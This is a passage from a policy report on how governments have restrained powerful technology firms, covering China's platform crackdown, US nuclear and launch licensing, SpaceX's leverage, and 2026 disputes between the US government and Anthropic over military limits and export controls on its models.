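That recommendation relies too heavily on share prices. Investors can calculate the cost of a fine at once, but the cost of a new conduct rule may take years to emerge. A fine can therefore produce the clearest fall in the share price even if the rule changes the company more. In Europe, the threat of daily penalties did more to change Apple's terms than the fine.

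A small fall may also mean that investors saw the decision coming. If a decision will cost a company an amount L, and investors already think it has a probability q, the announcement reduces the company's value by only:

(1 − q) × L

Suppose an order will cost a $2 trillion company $40 billion, and investors are already 90% sure of it. The company's market value falls by $4 billion on the day of the order, or 0.2%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary trading. If investors had feared something worse, the shares would rise, even though the order costs the company $40 billion.

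Share prices are even less informative about safety. They would barely move after a rule that required a cheap but effective safeguard, because it would hardly affect profits, but could fall sharply after a badly designed rule that cost billions and prevented nothing. An event study measures shareholders' expected losses, which helps in judging whether a penalty will deter, but not how much the public gains.

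### China's crackdown

China comes closest to an experiment in restraining large technology companies with little interference from courts. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to begin. An industry participant told AVCJ, which covers private investment in Asia, that Ant was mainly a lender and that regulators had begun to treat it like a bank. The competition authority published draft rules for internet platforms the same month, and the final rules took effect when they were published on February 7, 2021.

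That April the authority fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, less than four months after announcing its investigation. Officials also warned 34 of the largest internet companies to stop monopolistic practices or face similar treatment, according to eMarketer's *Chinas tech startups generated a record 131B in 2021*. In July app stores had to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. A year later the internet regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion for mishandling data.

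The Chinese companies gave in quickly. Alibaba publicly accepted its penalty and promised to comply, and Didi left the New York Stock Exchange within a year of listing there. Google, by contrast, is still appealing the outcome of a lawsuit filed in October 2020, the month before regulators stopped Ant's listing.

The size of the fines can't explain the difference. Alibaba's was about 2.6% of its annual revenue, by Chou and Wang's figures, while the Commission's 2018 fine on Google over Android was about 3.7%. Chinese officials had shown that they could also cancel a share sale or remove an app overnight, and a company had little hope that a judge would stop them. So the fine was only a small part of the punishment a disobedient company could expect.

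The effect on competition was less impressive. Venture capitalists disagree about how antitrust enforcement affects start-ups, according to ProMarket. Some think it protects new companies from dominant ones, while others fear that large companies will stop buying start-ups, which is how many early investors get their money back.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, compares investment and new company formation across 168 Chinese industries from 2020 to 2022. Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Didi had been heavily involved in 41 of these industries before China's February 2021 antitrust rules for platforms. After the rules, the number of investments per month in those 41 industries fell by 22.66% relative to the other 127, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%.

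The fall was mainly in early funding, which pays for companies that have not yet proved their ideas. The researchers think investors could no longer tell which business models the government would tolerate. They found no sign that investors had moved their money abroad. New companies in the exposed industries also became less likely to resemble the large platforms, perhaps because their founders wanted to avoid attention.

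The percentages measure a gap between two groups of industries rather than a national loss. If each group receives 100 investments a month and ten then move from the exposed group to the other, the exposed group has 90 and the other 110, a gap of about 18%, although the national total is unchanged. Some investment probably did shift this way, since eMarketer reports that Chinese start-ups raised a record $131 billion in 2021 despite the crackdown. Beijing also intervened in finance, data security and private tutoring during the same period, so the antitrust rules may not have caused the whole gap.

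Later figures look much worse but are weaker evidence. Fortune (2024) cites the research company IT Juzi, which counted 51,302 new companies in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023. IT Juzi's chief executive warned that the data do not include all start-ups. The number of new companies also peaked two years before the crackdown, so other causes must explain at least part of the decline.

While the campaign was under way, the legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in *Agility Over Stability* (2021) that such a sudden swing in policy itself creates risks for public welfare and global investment, and could threaten China's social and financial stability. Officials could act quickly because they did not have to justify each step to an independent court, and for the same reason investors could not predict the next step. Courts would not remove the problem entirely, though. Rong and colleagues point to similar side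 effects from privacy laws in Europe and California.

China had the authority and the will to restrain its largest technology companies, and it did so quickly enough to matter for AI. By the standards in the first section, the crackdown did very well on compliance and speed and poorly on independent review. It showed the companies that the government was in charge. If the aim was to make room for new competitors, it seems to have failed in the first two years.

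### Applying the results to AI developers

The search studies are most relevant to how AI products reach their users. Google can put its Gemini assistant on Android phones, as it did with its search engine. If people treat assistants as they treat search engines, the preinstalled assistant will keep most of its users even when a menu offers alternatives. The default should matter less to people who have already tried several assistants, because the experiment suggests that much of a default's effect comes from users not trying the alternatives.

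Forced sharing is riskier in AI than it was in telephones. The nearest equivalent to making Bell license its patents for free would be ordering a developer to hand over a model's trained parameters. Such an order might help start-ups as much as the 1956 decree did, but it would also permanently give them any dangerous abilities the model had. A safety regulator might mind the fall in Chinese start-ups less than a competition official would, because fewer developers are easier to inspect. The fall would still be a loss if the missing companies would have built better safeguards.

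None of these studies measures whether a government prevented a rare disaster, and studies of this kind could hardly do so. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without regulation and 0.5% with a good law. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% without the law and 95% with it, so officials could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the law worked. Even a century without a catastrophe would be only about 1.7 times as likely with the law as without it. Comparing countries would not help much either, because a model released in one country can cause harm in another.

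Officials will have to rely on more frequent events, such as failed safety tests, stolen models and accidents that almost became serious. These can show whether developers have changed their behaviour, if officials know how to interpret them. If reported incidents double in the year after a reporting law takes effect, the models may have become more dangerous, or companies may only be reporting accidents they would previously have concealed.

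## How states controlled nuclear energy and rockets

People who expect governments to control AI developers often cite nuclear energy and rockets. In the United States, both began as military programmes, and the government only later licensed private companies to run their own reactors and launch their own rockets. Its early control of nuclear material was about as complete as state control of a technology has ever been. Its control of rockets has weakened because it now depends heavily on one company, SpaceX.

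### State ownership

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, relied heavily on private companies. DuPont, for instance, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, but the government paid for and owned them. When the war ended, Congress therefore had to decide what to do with plants and scientists that the government already controlled, since there was no independent nuclear industry to bring under control.

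The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put them under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, with extraordinary powers:

- The commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Anyone who already had some received compensation and lost title to it.
- Only the commission could own a plant able to make enough material for a bomb. Companies could operate such plants under contract, with frequent inspections.
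- Anyone who wanted to sell or export uranium after mining it needed a licence.
- All data on nuclear weapons, fuel production and nuclear power were secret unless the commission released them. Someone who disclosed such data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.
- Congress cancelled existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making their material, again with compensation.

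Nuclear material was a point of control, this report's term for a scarce input through which a state can govern a whole technology. A company that knew how to build a bomb still could not build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either took an enormous plant. The main building of one wartime uranium plant in Tennessee was half a mile long, so nobody could have secretly run a private plant that size.

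The law restrained companies that wanted to enter the field. In 1953 they told Congress that they could make no progress on nuclear power while the data stayed secret. The law was much less effective against other countries. Spies helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied designs for uranium centrifuges and took them to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A government can therefore control its own companies almost completely and still fail to stop their technical knowledge from spreading to other countries.

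### Private reactors under licence

Congress ended the government monopoly after eight years, though companies had not forced it to. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would lead the world in civilian nuclear power. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under licences lasting up to 40 years. Licence holders had to follow the commission's safety rules and give it technical information, and foreign-controlled companies could not hold licences. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the commission could suspend licences, take back nuclear material or order a private plant to operate.

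The government still owned the fuel at first. Congress ended mandatory government ownership in 1964, but the U.S. Code (2023) still provides for government control of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". Control therefore did not depend on ownership, and a company that owned both a reactor and its fuel still needed permission to switch the reactor on.

A company needed a permit to build a reactor and, once it was built, a licence to load fuel and run it. The commission could therefore approve construction while safety questions remained open. But refusing the licence would then waste a finished plant, which put pressure on officials to accept the answers to those questions.

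The commission had its own reasons to approve applications. Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and the commission also still made nuclear weapons. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor in Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was pending, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission granted the permit in August by three votes to one, and refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

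The commission went easy on safety mainly because the government wanted to win a technological race. Members of Congress were pressing the commission for faster progress, and some wanted the government to build reactors itself. This does not look like industry capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because many electricity companies were hesitant about nuclear power and the commission was trying to persuade them to invest. Any government that wants its AI developers to beat a foreign rival has a similar conflict of interest, even if no developer lobbies it.

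Companies also had some structural power. Private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor, far too little for a serious accident. In 1957 a manager at General Electric told Congress that the company would stop work on a reactor in Illinois unless the government provided more. Congress agreed to cover another $500 million. But Senator Clinton Anderson, who was angry about the Michigan permit, attached safety reforms to the insurance bill. The reforms made the advisers' reports public and required a public hearing for every reactor application. The commission disliked them but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. When a company needs government help, legislators may have an opportunity to impose rules that the company would otherwise resist.

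Anderson's staff had also considered splitting the commission in two but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to find enough qualified people. By the 1970s both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the split, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *History*. President Gerald Ford signed the law in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), and the NRC took over safety in January 1975, correcting a conflict of interest that was already obvious in 1956.

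Even an independent regulator with the power to refuse a licence could miss a danger. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The accident caused no major release of the most dangerous radiation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then paid much more attention to operators' training and to small equipment failures that could grow into large ones.

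### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

That same month, the government used the secrecy rules against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. This was not a complete defence under the Atomic Energy Act, because information about weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it.

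In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that a later court could correct this mistake. Wrongly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a bomb, though he did not consider it a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes advanced industry and many skilled people.

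The order lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how other publications made it pointless. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the same ideas. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a second letter, from a member of the public who had worked out the secret. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

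The government lost control of the design, but no private group has built a hydrogen bomb with it, because the materials and factories were still out of reach. Physical barriers like these give less protection against the theft of an AI model. Someone who steals the file containing a model's trained parameters needs suitable computers to run it, but can skip the expensive research and training. Warren's comparison of the two mistakes could well persuade a judge to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but winning the case would achieve little if a copy leaked while it was in progress.

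### From missiles to launch licences

The first large rockets were weapons. Germany fired V-2 missiles at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945, and American and Soviet engineers built on the design after the war. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 on a rocket it had developed to carry nuclear warheads. The United States put its first astronaut into orbit in 1962 on a converted Atlas missile. American companies made the rockets, but the government bought them and decided what they carried.

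As demand for launches outgrew NASA's capacity, some manufacturers offered to sell launches themselves, according to *Commercial Space Industry* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1982 the company Space Services launched the first privately funded American rocket, from an island off Texas. The FAA says the company had to deal with 18 agencies and 22 statutes for one short test. Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act in 1984 partly to make this easier, and the FAA now issues the licences.

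The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes how the FAA decides whether to license a launch. The agency estimates the danger to people and property, considers environmental effects, and requires insurance for the largest loss that is reasonably likely. It also consults the Defense and State Departments about national security and foreign policy. It normally has 180 days to decide. It does not judge whether the rocket will complete its mission, because that is the company's responsibility. American companies need an FAA licence even when they launch from another country.

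Congress also told the office to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches, ten years after it had split the Atomic Energy Commission for both promoting and regulating nuclear energy. The conflict is less dangerous here because a rocket accident generally threatens fewer people than a reactor accident.

Space rockets and long-range missiles use much the same technology, so governments restrict exports as well. In 1987 seven countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement that now has 35 members. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. American law also treats technical advice to foreigners as an export. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed, and Loral took part in the review of the accident. The US government accused Loral of giving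 China unlicensed help to improve its rockets, and in 2002 Loral agreed to pay $20 million.

These rules probably slowed the spread of missiles, but Iran and North Korea built them anyway. The rules also cost American companies sales. After Congress put satellites under the stricter regulations for weapons in 1999, European manufacturers attracted customers by advertising satellites without American parts.

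### Dependence on SpaceX

SpaceX now carries out five of every six American launches, including launches of its own satellites. Congress had encouraged federal agencies to buy launches from private companies instead of running their own, and SpaceX became by far the most successful seller. This saved the government money but made it harder for officials to threaten the company.

In September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023. In June SpaceX used a new control room and skipped a required readiness check before the FAA had approved either change, for which the FAA proposed a fine of $350,000. In July SpaceX used a new fuel depot, also without approval, and the FAA proposed a fine of $283,009. SpaceX was charging about $70 million per launch at the time, so the proposed fines together were less than 1% of the price of one launch. If waiting for approval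 would have delayed a launch, breaking the rules may have cost SpaceX less than waiting.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the fines "lawfare" and threatened to sue (Einhorn, 2024, *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for 'regulatory overreach'*). According to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*, SpaceX told legislators that it had informed the FAA of the changes and that the FAA had not stopped it. Payload also reported that fines for breaking a launch licence are rare. SpaceX had paid a $175,000 fine in 2023. It could afford much larger fines, since its stock market listing in June 2026 was the biggest in history (Washington Examiner, *SpaceX becomes largest IPO, making Elon Musk the first trillionaire*).

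Grounding a rocket is a more serious penalty, and the FAA's record of using it is mixed. Early in 2025, two of SpaceX's very large Starship rockets exploded near busy air routes. One airliner carrying 283 passengers was running low on fuel and had to cross a zone where debris might fall. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) found that neither the FAA nor the transportation secretary tried to suspend or revoke Starship's licence.

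After a Starship booster failed on its way back from a test in May 2026, the FAA halted flights until SpaceX had investigated. The agency closed its review on July 13, more than seven weeks after the failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). SpaceX waited, presumably because it could not launch a 120-metre rocket in secret. The weakness of this method is that officials relied on SpaceX for much of what they knew, because the company led the investigation itself, as Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) explains.

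Officials can also weaken their own position by using their power for the wrong reasons. In April 2026 the California Coastal Commission apologised to Musk to settle a lawsuit. According to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk gets an apology from California regulators*, the commission acknowledged that its members had made "improper" remarks about his political beliefs at a hearing on SpaceX's launches.

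A quarrel between President Trump and Elon Musk in June 2025 showed how much the federal government needed SpaceX. Trump suggested saving money by cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin to retire Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. Dragon was the only American craft NASA could rely on for the trip, because Boeing's competing capsule had returned without its crew the previous year after technical faults. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to buy seats from Russia. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after a social media user he didn't know advised him to calm down.

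Neither side carried out its threat, so nobody learned who would have won. If they had, the government could have tried to use emergency powers to keep Dragon flying, and SpaceX would have lost billions of dollars in contracts. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed those contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them without harming NASA and the military. This fits the theory of mutual dependence.

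Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave Musk influence over the war in Ukraine, whose army came to depend on it after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX disputed the report. The Pentagon began paying part of the cost under a 2023 contract, which gave it more influence over the service.

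The Starlink case is weaker evidence against state power than it first appears. Ukraine had no authority over an American company, and there is no sign that Washington ordered SpaceX to provide the coverage and was refused. But a private businessman made a decision that governments normally reserve for themselves. Because SpaceX now owns xAI, any dispute over xAI's models would also involve the company that carries American astronauts.

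### Comparing the technologies

Frontier AI shares some features with each of the older technologies.

| | Nuclear energy | Rockets | Search and app stores | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it first | The state, with contractors | The state, with contractors | Private companies | Private companies |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Engines, launch sites, experienced engineers | Users and their data | Advanced chips, electricity, researchers |
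| Visibility of violations | High for large plants and bomb tests | Very high for launches | Low, since they lie in contracts and software | High for large data centres, low for what a model can do |
| Ease of copying | Designs are easy to copy, materials are not | Hard without factories and experience | Software is easy to copy, a user base is not | Very easy once someone has the model's file |
| Main customer | The military, then electricity companies | Governments and satellite operators | Advertisers, app developers and the public | Businesses and the public, with growing government use |
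| The state's dependence on the firm | Low at first, because it owned the plants | High for SpaceX | Low for most core functions | Growing, though it can often switch developers |

Like search, AI came from private companies, so officials start with little knowledge of it and own little of it. Its physical needs are closer to those of nuclear energy, at least while developers train new models in large data centres. AI is easier to copy than the other three.

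### The argument from the atomic bomb

Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, defends the nuclear analogy much as Ben Thompson did, but he imagines a company that invents the atomic bomb in 1945. The company offers President Truman two bombs on the condition that a switch disables them near cities. It keeps its own bombs and the ability to override the switch. Torenberg compares this to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He concludes that anyone who objects to government control must explain why somebody else deserves the power.

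Torenberg works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in competitors of Anthropic, including xAI and Mistral, and in military suppliers such as Anduril. The firm may therefore profit if Anthropic loses the dispute, though his argument could still be right.

To support the prediction that states will control frontier developers, the analogy needs five premises:

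1. Advanced AI is, or will become, a weapon as decisive as the atomic bomb.
2. States do not leave decisive weapons in private hands.
3. AI has a point of control that works as well as nuclear material did.
4. Officials will recognise a dangerous capability in time to act.
5. The state can take control without losing what makes the companies valuable.

The claim that AI will be decisive is the most speculative. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, accepts that a sudden breakthrough could give one country an overwhelming advantage. But he points out that the bomb's power was obvious at once, whereas technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to spread through the economy. If AI becomes powerful gradually, there may be no single event like Hiroshima that leads a government to take control of it.

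History gives more support to the idea that states keep decisive weapons for themselves. No company has ever owned a nuclear weapon. Governments have also taken over private property in wartime. Rehman cites the telegraph network in the American Civil War and the merchant fleet in the Second World War. But in those wars governments seized familiar equipment, and in the nuclear case the state had the weapon first. No government has taken a decisive new weapon from a company that invented it independently. States also let private companies build most of their weapons, as long as the state decides how to use them. A developer could therefore remain private and very profitable but lose its say over military use.

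In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe defends state control on principle. He argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can have, because it exists for all its people and answers to them. This is a good reason to want an elected government in charge, though it doesn't show that the government will succeed. The argument is much weaker for a dictatorship or for officials who act in secret.

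Governments can only partly control AI by restricting its physical inputs. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that advanced chips are a scarce input to AI, much as enriched uranium is to a bomb. The resemblance weakens once a model exists, because models can be copied. If thieves steal enough plutonium for 100 bombs and the police recover 99% of it, the thieves can build only one bomb, but if the police delete 99 of 100 stolen copies of a model, the thieves can copy the one that remains. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone with an open model can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

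They also point out that AI has no clear line between civilian and military use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. An AI model that helps a chemist find a new medicine may also help someone make a nerve agent, with no visible change to the model.

Rehman considers whether officials will recognise the danger from AI, and compares it with the Soviet bomb test of 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the test in filters within weeks, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence. Nothing similar would reveal that a rival had built a far more capable AI system. Rehman is mainly concerned with foreign countries, and a government has better options at home. It can require its own developers to report their test results and admit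 inspectors, as Congress required of nuclear contractors in 1946. The inspectors could still miss an ability that the developer itself had not noticed.

The hardest part of a takeover might be keeping the companies useful afterwards. In 1946 the government already owned the nuclear plants and employed many of the scientists, so the Atomic Energy Commission inherited a working organisation. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. A government that took over a frontier developer would need its engineers to stay. The United States has moved reactors from state ownership to private companies under licence, but it has no comparable experience of bringing a frontier technology from private companies into state ownership.

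The objections to the analogy are therefore mainly reasons not to expect a state monopoly on AI. Klyman and Piliero recommend rules on behaviour instead, including risk assessments before companies release advanced models. They also suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

Launch licences may be a better model for AI than the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The public release of an AI model, like a launch, happens on a known date, so a government can demand tests and insurance beforehand and delay the next release after an accident. The comparison works less well for a model that a developer uses only internally, since there may be no public release for officials to stop.

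## United States government orders to AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration used its power directly against the two leading American AI developers. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude, but Anthropic has never done so. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic complied within hours. White House officials also persuaded OpenAI to restrict the release of a new model.

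### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how these limits led to a dispute between the two sides.

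In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

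On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

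Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation on March 3, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

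### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had used two different procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The government had first argued that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after the military installed it, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and that the government was discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model. Officials who feared sabotage would have been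 unlikely to do either. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion. The 2018 law in the case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it does not work as the government needs. The majority held that the manipulator does not need a bad motive. Anthropic had said it has no remote switch for turning Claude off, but the judges answered that the company shapes the behaviour of every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. They also held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

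Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive acts, not restrictions a supplier states openly, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that any developer replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The continued negotiations are good evidence that officials did not fear sabotage. They are consistent with the majority's account, because a customer who wants better terms has reason to keep negotiating. But if that account is right, the Pentagon used a law meant for untrustworthy suppliers to pressure a supplier in a contract negotiation.

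On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stands in the meantime. Preliminary rulings in March and April had split similarly, and MeriTalk reported then that defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

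### Power used against a safety limit

Anthropic had barred some uses of its model, partly because it thought the model was unsafe for them. The Pentagon was trying to remove those limits. If it had succeeded, it would have restrained Anthropic and also removed a safeguard for the public.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful operations. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. These are serious reasons to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but they do not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude in its civilian business.

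Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure, although it told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon never invoked the Defense Production Act, so it is unknown whether it could have forced an unwilling developer to supply a model. It did not need the Act, because OpenAI agreed to provide AI for classified work a day after the clash with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which fits the theory of mutual dependence.

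### A review system that was meant to be voluntary

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model for defence. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that the government approve AI models much as it approves medicines.

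The White House settled on a much weaker draft executive order, under which developers could choose to give the government access to powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach.

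Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It cut the review period to 30 days and required agencies to design a secret test to decide which models the order should cover. It also stated that its section on model reviews did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS doubted that the order would change much, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, nevertheless suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

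The cancelled ceremony is good evidence of the industry's influence, since the final order gave the government only a third of the review time proposed in the draft. But the industry did not control the administration, which took its most forceful action against an AI company ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The June shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are built on the same model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

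Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In his view, it amounted to letting users operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic says the method exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any "foreign person" access to them, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*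 says Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a message about every minute. Fable stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*), less than five hours after the letter arrived.

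Anthropic complied under protest. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier models, since no developer can make safeguards that nobody can get around. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

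### What Anthropic changed

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the restrictions "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The government lifted its controls on Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

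By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several promises to the government:

- officials will get earlier access to models that advance abilities important to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- Anthropic will quickly report serious ways around its safeguards;
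- it will provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- it will work with other developers on a common, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, so these promises are only partial evidence that the government restrained it. The filter is a clearer concession, because the company considered the reported weakness minor.

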